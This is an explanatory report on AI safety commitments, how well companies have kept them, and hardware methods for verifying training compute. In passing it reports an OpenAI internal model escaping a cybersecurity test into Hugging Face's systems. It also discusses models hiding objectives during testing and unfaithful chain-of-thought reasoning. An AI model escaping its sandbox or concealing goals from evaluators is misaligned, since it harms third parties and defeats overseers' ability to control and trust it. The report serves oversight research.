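# Safety commitments on building AI and on using it, and how each can be verified

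## What separates a promise about building AI from a promise about using it?

AI companies and governments make two kinds of safety promise. Development-stage commitments cover how a company trains, secures, tests and internally uses a model, and whether it releases the model. Use-stage commitments cover how a company serves a released model, which customers may have access to it, and what they may do with it. Governments also make use-stage commitments about their own use of AI.

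A company can loosen a promise about building AI while keeping one about using it. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued a new safety policy that dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive refused the Pentagon's demand to lift two limits on use, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

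### From the first training run to the customer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A training run's size is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later rounds of training. A developer with efficient methods could reach the highest capability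 of the day with less compute, so a model could be frontier in the everyday sense without meeting the legal definition.

Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines. In reinforcement learning, one of the main techniques, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises the rest. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read those steps for signs of trouble. The Decoder reported that in March 2026 OpenAI reaffirmed a promise specific to this stage of training, that it would not apply direct optimisation pressure to its frontier models' chains of thought. The worry is that training a model to produce tidy reasoning will lead it to write reasoning that no longer reflects how it reached its answer.

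Meanwhile, the company tests the model under its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated precautions. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The precautions may include tighter security around the weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The most drastic precaution is a pause. In a pause commitment, the company promises to stop training or withhold release until stated precautions are in place.

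Staff often use the model before any customer does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The company then decides whether to release the model, which means making it available to people outside the company. It can keep the weights and offer the model as a service, or it can publish the weights, which creates an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer. Companies commonly publish a system card at release, describing the model's abilities, limitations and safety tests.

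Commitments about building AI cover the work up to and including the decision to release a model, while commitments about using it cover what the company does with the model afterwards. California's legislators drew the legal line for "deploy" at nearly the same point. Under their definition, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Access mainly for evaluation does not count, so a company can let an outside tester examine a model before launch without deploying it.

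From then on the company serves the model, running it on its own or rented computers to answer customers' requests. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and some abilities require separate approval. For example, Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes safeguards that restrict security work ranging from writing ransomware to searching for software flaws, and a programme through which security professionals can apply for access on some models.

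Promises also differ in form. A promiser can commit to act, to refrain from acting, to disclose something, or to reach an outcome without specifying how. Ten common promises sort as follows.

| Promise | Kind | Form | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training or withhold release until precautions are in place | Development | Refrain | Staff (training); anyone (release) |
| Keep the weights secure from theft | Development | Outcome | The company's security team, if the thief leaves traces |
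| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Development | Act | Staff and any outside testers |
| Publish a system card | Development | Disclose | Anyone |
| Do not train against the model's visible reasoning | Development | Refrain | A few engineers |
| Run filters against misuse | Use (borderline) | Act | Customers who probe the filters |
| Check customers' identity before granting risky access | Use | Act | Applicants and staff |
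| Bar use for certain weapons or for surveillance | Use | Refrain | The customer; the developer, if it can see the requests |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | Use | Refrain | The state's own military |
| Report serious incidents | Either, depending on where the incident began | Disclose | Staff and victims |

### Cases near the line

A misuse filter is a program, often a small AI model, that scans requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Developers sometimes build these filters because a development-stage document requires it. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, credits the earlier versions with pushing it to develop classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. But a filter runs each time a customer sends a request, and the company can weaken it, or switch it off for one customer, without changing the model. That is a good reason to treat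 the promise to run it as a use-stage commitment. Training the model to refuse is a development matter, because the refusal is then built into the model's weights. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

Internal deployment is harder to classify. It looks like use, since employees give the model real work, and the stakes can be higher than when a model serves customers. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may have write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. But two facts favour counting internal deployment as development. Outsiders get none of the user reports, independent research or press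 coverage that follow a public product, so the evidence, like the evidence about training, is held inside the company. And a model that helps design its successor shapes what the company will later release.

The classification can wrongly suggest that an unreleased model endangers nobody outside the company developing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of an isolated cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model was the main driver. The meaning of "deploy" also varies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds that, in most of the cases it covers, the word can be read to mean more than public or commercial release. California's legislators kept the narrow definition and added separate duties for internal use, including regularly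 sending the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model on private machines and train away its safeguards. The developer has no request log to inspect and no account to close, so it can't see misuse or stop it. A licence may still forbid certain uses, and the developer could sue a violator it happened to identify. Anyone who wants to limit the use of an open-weight model has to do so before release, through what the developer trains into the model and whether it publishes the weights at all, because the developer can't recall the copies afterwards.

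AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, are hard to fit into separate stages of development, testing and operation. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps these stages to match existing standards, but says that agents blur the boundaries between them and that tests before deployment predict agents' behaviour poorly. If so, a promise to test before release gives less assurance about an agent than about a chatbot, so more depends on what the company monitors after release.

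### Who sees a breach, who gains, and what harm a promise prevents

How far an outsider should rely on a promise depends on who can see a breach, who gains from one, and what harm the promise prevents if kept. Knowing whether the promise is about building AI or using it does not settle this.

Anyone can notice a missing system card, but a change to the rewards in reinforcement learning may be visible only to a handful of engineers. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees, could see such changes too. More people have evidence of how AI is used, though that evidence is often partial. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing a public product will not reveal deployments that the company keeps private. A dishonest company might also recognise the tester and fake good behaviour.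 Victims may see the damage without knowing its source. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face traced the July intrusion to an autonomous agent but did not know which model powered it until OpenAI came forward the following week.

A company that breaks a promise about building AI is the main beneficiary, because skipping a test or resuming a paused run gets its product out sooner. When the promise is about using AI, the customer may also want the company to break it. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A quiet exception would have helped both those firms and Anthropic's sales.

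California law offers one measure of the scale of harm. It defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Securing a model's weights does a lot to prevent such incidents, because a thief who runs the model privately avoids every filter and identity check. The limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon do little to prevent them, because the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Amodei defends the limit on surveillance on grounds of liberty, and argues that some of the surveillance he objects to is currently legal.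 A promise can therefore matter a good deal even if it does little to prevent catastrophe as the law defines it.

### Why promises to refrain are the hardest to check

One good piece of evidence can confirm that a promise to act was kept, and whoever made the promise has every reason to produce it. A company that promised a test, for example, can hand over the results. Promises to disclose are even easier to check in one way, because the public notices when a document fails to appear, though not when a published document leaves something out. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, of the voluntary commitments 16 companies made to the White House, only the one on public reporting came with any way for the public to check it.

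Verifying a promise means establishing from evidence, and not from the promiser's word alone, whether it is being kept. A promise to refrain covers everything the promiser does, so the evidence has to cover everything too. Baker and colleagues apply this to rules on large-scale computing. If a rule says a company must run the model it claims to run, and not a cheaper one, the verifier only has to check that the declared work happened as declared. To verify a promise not to train a certain kind of model, the verifier must examine the declared training for the forbidden features, show that the declared data centres did no undeclared work on a large scale, and show that no large undeclared data centres exist.

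*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out a method for the middle step under the name compute accounting. Suppose that a developer's data centres can perform *C* operations in a year, and that the developer proves what its workloads were, at *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on operations each. The unexplained remainder is

*C* − (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

If no proven workload was part of a forbidden run, and the remaining capacity is too small for one, then no forbidden run took place in those data centres. If runs above 10²⁶ operations are banned and yearly capacity is 10²⁷, the developer has to account for at least 90% of capacity. If a verifier can confirm only 80%, the remaining 20% is enough for a run of twice the permitted size. The calculation doesn't cover any data centre missing from *C*.

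The proofs could come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can prove which program it ran without revealing the data. However, Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions. Verifiers would have somewhat less to do if they first excluded hardware that could not support a large run, such as personal computers, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes.

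Compute accounting does not help verify a promise about what happens inside a permitted run. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while it trained its Mythos model. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The runs were legitimate, and an inspector checking their compute accounts would have found nothing wrong. A company can evidently do what it means to avoid without knowing it, and then even its honest answers to an inspector would mislead.

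Promises to reach an outcome are about as hard to verify as promises not to train a model when the outcome is the absence of something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals the objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. The verifier at least has a known model to examine, and better tools for reading its internal workings might one day show whether it has such an objective, whereas a promise not to train a model may leave the verifier with nothing to examine.

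How easily outsiders can detect a broken promise depends largely on whether the forbidden act happens in public. A company that promises to withhold a model from the market cannot break that promise in secret, because a general release exposes the model to outsiders. A state that promises to limit its own military use of AI can hide a breach far more easily, because it uses the AI itself, no customer or supplier has to know, and military secrecy is routine. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, lists the technical means for states to prove such claims to one another among the problems still open.

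## What have companies and governments promised, and how much have they kept?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, leading AI developers made four sets of voluntary public promises: two at the White House, one at a summit in Seoul and one at the invitation of King Charles III. Most of the specific promises concern how companies build models, and hardly any limit what customers may do with those models. There is little evidence on whether developers have kept their promises, because the fullest study covers only the oldest set and the two newest sets date from the autumn and winter of 2026.

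### The White House commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that the government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

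Three of the eight promises concern development. The companies promised to red-team their models for major public releases, which means attacking the models to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also promised to secure the weights of unreleased models and to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety test results.

Two of the commitments concern use. Companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their systems, and to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for the audio and images that publicly available systems produce. The promise to share information about risks with governments and other companies covers both building and use. The remaining two, on researching societal risks and helping with problems such as climate change, concern neither. No clause restricts what customers may do. The closest commits companies to report which uses of a model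 are inappropriate, but doesn't require them to prevent those uses.

The commitments signed in July covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could have signed them and never built a model they applied to. The version signed in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, so weaker developers also had commitments to keep when they improved on their own models.

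### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China.

Almost everything the companies signed concerns development. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also made a pause commitment, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two signatories could both keep the promise while tolerating very different risks.

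A transparency clause lets companies withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. An outsider who finds a gap in the published record therefore can't tell whether the company withheld the details under this clause or didn't do the work.

Whether a company has published a framework is the easiest thing to track. In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, compared with 20 that had signed. A published framework doesn't show whether a company's staff follow it.

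### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the third set of promises on 29 September 2026. It has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Singh (2026), in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*, quotes Trump calling it "almost like a Constitution in a way". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

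The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier sets but not this one.

*Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord's four commitments. Companies are to maintain internal controls that detect problems, review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards independently review the auditors' reports. These commitments mainly cover building AI, although the controls could also detect problems in a model that customers already use. None of them restricts who may buy a model or for what purpose. The company hires the auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's own board.

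The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to five deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

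The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and publish a process for controls that stop models from reaching digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. OpenAI's models reached systems in this way during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

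Outsiders will be able to check some of these deadlines, because anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap by New Year's Day. They will find it much harder to judge whether a new safety team has the staff and authority to do anything. The promise about the board meeting is weaker, since a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably kept its word.

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan points out. The News International reports that it is also unclear what happens to a company that does not comply. The five deadlines do not specify what the auditors may inspect, how strict a minimum standard must be, or whether the public will see any findings. A company could meet all five before its auditor had examined any models. The deadlines apply only to the companies, although the government also signed the accord.

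### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between leaders, published ten principles for AI on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the foundation developed them with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, and does not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation.

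The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The last is a commitment about use, because it concerns what people allow a finished system to decide, and a hospital or an army could breach it as easily as a developer could. The first two are general aims that do not apply specifically to building AI or to using it, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show a company had broken them.

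Accounts differ on whether any company signed the document. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document has no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. If Faisal is right, a company that ignored a principle could fairly say that it had helped draft the document but had not promised to follow it.

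### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest study of compliance with the first White House commitments. It used excerpts from the White House text to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then applied these to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 judgements. Two researchers scored each one separately. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The study counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

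The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Stage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | Use | 92% |
| Public reporting | Development | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Neither | 55% |
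| Sharing information about risks | Both | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Development | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Neither | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Use | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Development | 23% (17% in the study's abstract) |

The study gives two figures for the security of model weights because Palantir gets full marks in the detailed scores but zero in the text. By either figure, companies scored lowest on this commitment, and at least ten of the 16 scored zero.

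Some individual indicators are more informative than the averages. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House's list. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

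Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of six large developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members may have behaved better, been better at publishing, or both. The forum had produced technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments.

An earlier inquiry had similar results. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. According to the later study's summary, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, public reporting and outside reports of flaws. It is somewhat reassuring that the two agree, but both depended heavily on what the companies chose to disclose.

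For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices, whether or not the companies had promised them. A company that promised little can therefore get a low grade even if it kept its promises. In the December 2025 edition, no company earned more than a C+.

### What a zero means

In the White House study, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing. Suppose that a share *p* of companies keep a promise, that a share *d* of those publish adequate proof, and that no company that breaks the promise manages to publish such proof. Then, among the companies that score zero, the share that kept the promise is

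*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If half of all companies keep a promise, and 90% of those publish proof, about 9% of the zeros given for lack of proof are unfair because the company kept its promise. If only 20% publish proof, about 44% of the zeros are unfair.

Half the companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws. Most of those zeros probably reflect what the companies did rather than what they disclosed, since a reward that nobody hears about attracts no reports. Low scores on securing model weights may partly reflect secrecy. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it detects disloyal staff, and the researchers accept that full openness could itself weaken security. But they add that at least one company met each security indicator based on public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

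Scores can also overstate what a company has done. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on shared safety standards because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. The researchers credited any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct worked against it, because the White House had never defined what protecting children required. They were stricter where the wording of a commitment allowed it. For example, Salesforce claimed credit for its rewards programme but got none because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

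Even a company that deserves its point might have done the same without the promise, so the point does not show that the promise changed anything. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet each part of it. This would help separate new conduct from old if the companies also described what they did before the commitment.

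### A breach that anyone could see

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, its version of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google had promised at the White House to report publicly on its models' safety tests, and at Seoul to be open about how it managed risk. People outside the company could see that the document was missing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

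Google argued that the March version was experimental, so the dispute was about whether an experimental version counts as a release, not about the facts. The label made little difference to the public, because people were already using the model before Google had published an account of its safety tests.

A yes-or-no scorecard would largely miss this kind of breach, because Google could earn the point for reporting its safety tests once the model card appeared, however late. Release and publication dates are public, so a tracker could easily record the delay for every model, though someone would still have to read the cards for omissions.

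### Do promises about use score better?

On paper, companies have kept their commitments on using AI better than their commitments on building it. In the detailed scores of the White House study, they earned 70 of a possible 96 points (73%) on the two use-stage commitments and 100 of 208 (48%) on the three development-stage commitments.

Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, but the researchers still gave them full marks for watermarking, which accounts for much of that lead. Without those scores, the use-stage figure falls to about 59%.

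Among the development-stage commitments, companies earned 64% on public reporting, which they fulfil by publishing, but only 29% on red-teaming and the security of weights combined, which they carry out in private. This suggests that visibility explains a good part of the difference between the two stages. It doesn't explain all of it, because companies also did badly on rewards for reporting flaws, which are public by nature.

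The comparison has a larger gap on the use side. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company enforced limits on its customers, because the companies promised no such limits in 2023. A high score for use therefore doesn't show whether a company keeps promises like the ones Anthropic defended against the Pentagon.

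## How can outsiders check what a company trains?

Outsiders can check some promises about training because a large training run leaves physical traces. It needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, and enough electricity to power and cool them for months. An outsider who can count the chips and establish what they did can put an upper limit on what the company trained. Inspectors could start counting immediately if companies let them in. But most methods for establishing what the chips did existed only as designs when the main technical reports on them came out in 2024 and 2025.

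### How many chips a large run needs

Training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Reinforcement learning adds to the total.

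Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs about 43 megawatts.

Baker and colleagues base their inspection scheme on chips. Electricity alone would be a poor basis because so many other activities use it, and algorithms and data would be worse because they fit in a very small space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Few firms make the chips, so they are easier to track from the factory. Searching for data centres is harder because a company may be able to train one model across several smaller sites that attract little attention.

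### Counting chips and checking a sample

Inspectors would begin with the company's declaration or factory records. They would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This requires no new technology, but it misses any chips that smugglers diverted before the first count.

Outsiders could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracts the key can sign replies from somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore predicts that remote checks will need better protection against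 tampering, either in new chips or in a second processor beside each existing chip.

Inspectors who want to examine chips closely, for signs of tampering or forbidden work, don't have to examine all of them. If a share *f* of the chips breaks the rule and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips are in breach, inspectors who make 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Larger violations take fewer checks to catch. If a company with 500,000 chips put 29,000 of them on a forbidden run, 5.8% would be in breach, and about 50 checks would give the same chance. Using only 5,000 chips would lower the odds of being caught, but the run would take about 580 days.

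The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they look at one. If they recognise only half, 300 checks catch a 1% violation about 78% of the time. Recognising violations is the harder part, because a chip used for a forbidden run looks exactly like one used for a permitted run.

### Logging the work and repeating some of it

A verifier needs a log to find out what the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare the code, data and resulting weights of each large job, along with some intermediate results, using technology that keeps this information secret from the verifier's staff. A company could write a false log, so the verifier also needs an independent way to test it.

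Outsiders can check a company's training by repeating part of it. During training, the company saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each, so that it can't alter them later without being detected. The verifier picks some intervals at random. For each, it loads the starting snapshot, trains on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the two match, the company very probably did the training it declared.

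The sampling formula applies here too. Suppose the company divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 1% of them. A verifier who repeats 300 intervals has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. This requires 3% of the original computation, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 1,000 chips about 87 days. That is manageable for a run that took 29,000 chips more than three months.

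Agreeing on where to repeat the work is much harder. The company has to hand over its most valuable secrets, so both sides must trust the data centre not to leak them, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order". Honest results may also differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences, which a company could try to exploit to cheat. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial repeat.

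Even a perfect repeat only confirms the entries in the log. A company could log one run honestly and leave another out.

### Proving a run with a trusted execution environment

A chip with a trusted execution environment could produce the log itself, giving the company less opportunity to falsify it. The company and the verifier would first agree on a program and inspect its code. Each would then supply encrypted data that only that program, running on that chip, could decrypt. The chip would run the program and sign the result. For training, the signed result could contain the number of operations, along with fingerprints of the code, data and weights, so the verifier could check the run against the rules without seeing the model.

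The method depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the company could replace that software, it could make the chip sign anything. The verifier must also trust whoever designed and made the chip, which is hard for a state when the manufacturer is in a rival state.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that would monitor the instructions and data passing in and out of the chip. If anyone broke the seal, the device would erase its signing key and could no longer certify its records. Many such processors could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing the exact number. The owner, or a group of states, could also set the device to block forbidden work, so that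 it would enforce rules as well as check compliance.

Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of the underlying technology, and the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But a safety test is a far smaller job than a training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reported that, as of April 2025, the versions for AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In a training run on 29,000 chips, every chip would have to produce records that fit together with the rest.

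### Accounting for everything a data centre did

To look for training runs that a company leaves out of its log, a verifier can use compute accounting, which subtracts the work the company has proven from its data centre's total capacity. The verifier has to know that capacity precisely, but useful capacity depends on how efficiently the company uses its chips. A company could claim that a declared run took 100 days because it was badly optimised, when it really took 90 and left ten days free for undeclared work.

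The verifier has to be more precise when the data centre is larger. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations is 8% of that, so the verifier has to account for more than 92% of the capacity. With a million chips, the forbidden run is only 0.8%, and an error of one percentage point could conceal it.

Baker and colleagues suggest two kinds of external device for detecting work missing from the log. A network tap would intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. A verifier could then compare both with the log. Either device could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions of the tap would need redesigned equipment around them. Someone still has to work out how efficiently a given job could run on given hardware and how much power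 it should draw. Without those estimates, a verifier using the sensors can't tell wasted capacity from hidden work.

A verifier could avoid much of this measurement by limiting the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. When many such groups train one model together, they must keep exchanging corrections to the weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, a full set takes up a terabyte, while an answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. A slow link would therefore let a company serve a model but make it impractical to use many groups for one large training run, and the verifier would need no access to the code. Training methods that need less communication would make this limit less effective.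 Reinforcement learning may also remain practical over slow links, because much of it consists of the model generating attempts at a task, which is the same kind of work as answering customers.

| Method | What it would detect or prevent | Readiness, according to the 2024–25 reports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Declared chips that go missing | Possible at once, given access | Smuggled chips, secret sites |
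| Remote location checks | Chips moved to another region | Needs more secure chips or an added processor | Theft of the signing key |
| Repeating logged work | False entries in the log | Proposal | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Trusted execution environment | Code or data that differ from the declaration | Early versions available | Attacks, and scaling up to a full run |
| Guarantee processor | Excess training compute, forbidden code | Design | A seal that states can't defeat |
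| Network taps and power sensors | Work missing from the log | Proposal | Telling waste from hidden work |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large runs across many groups | Minor changes to existing technology | Training that needs little communication |

The three reports differ mainly in emphasis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* most favors relying on physical access while the technology matures. It estimated in November 2024 that most methods would take years of research, but that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but says early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can support.

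Baker and colleagues recommend combining several independent methods, since a cheater will attack whichever is weakest. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states will probably be able to get around the hardware methods until research advances substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready.

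All three reports are about verification between rival states, so they assume a cheat with a government's resources. A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier task, because it can demand records and punish the company for falsifying them.

### What happens when training gets cheaper

A limit on training compute weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 29,000 chips 100 days to train would take about 4,800 chips the same time a year later, and about 800 after two years. The verifier's accounts would have to become more precise at the same pace. In the data centre with 100,000 chips, the training run that the verifier must rule out would shrink from 8% of yearly capacity to 1.3% within a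 year.

How quickly training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, covered only pretraining and left out whatever companies keep secret, so they may well understate progress at the frontier. The difference matters to a verifier because at sixfold a year the example run falls below 1,000 chips in less than two years, while at the slower rate it takes more than five.

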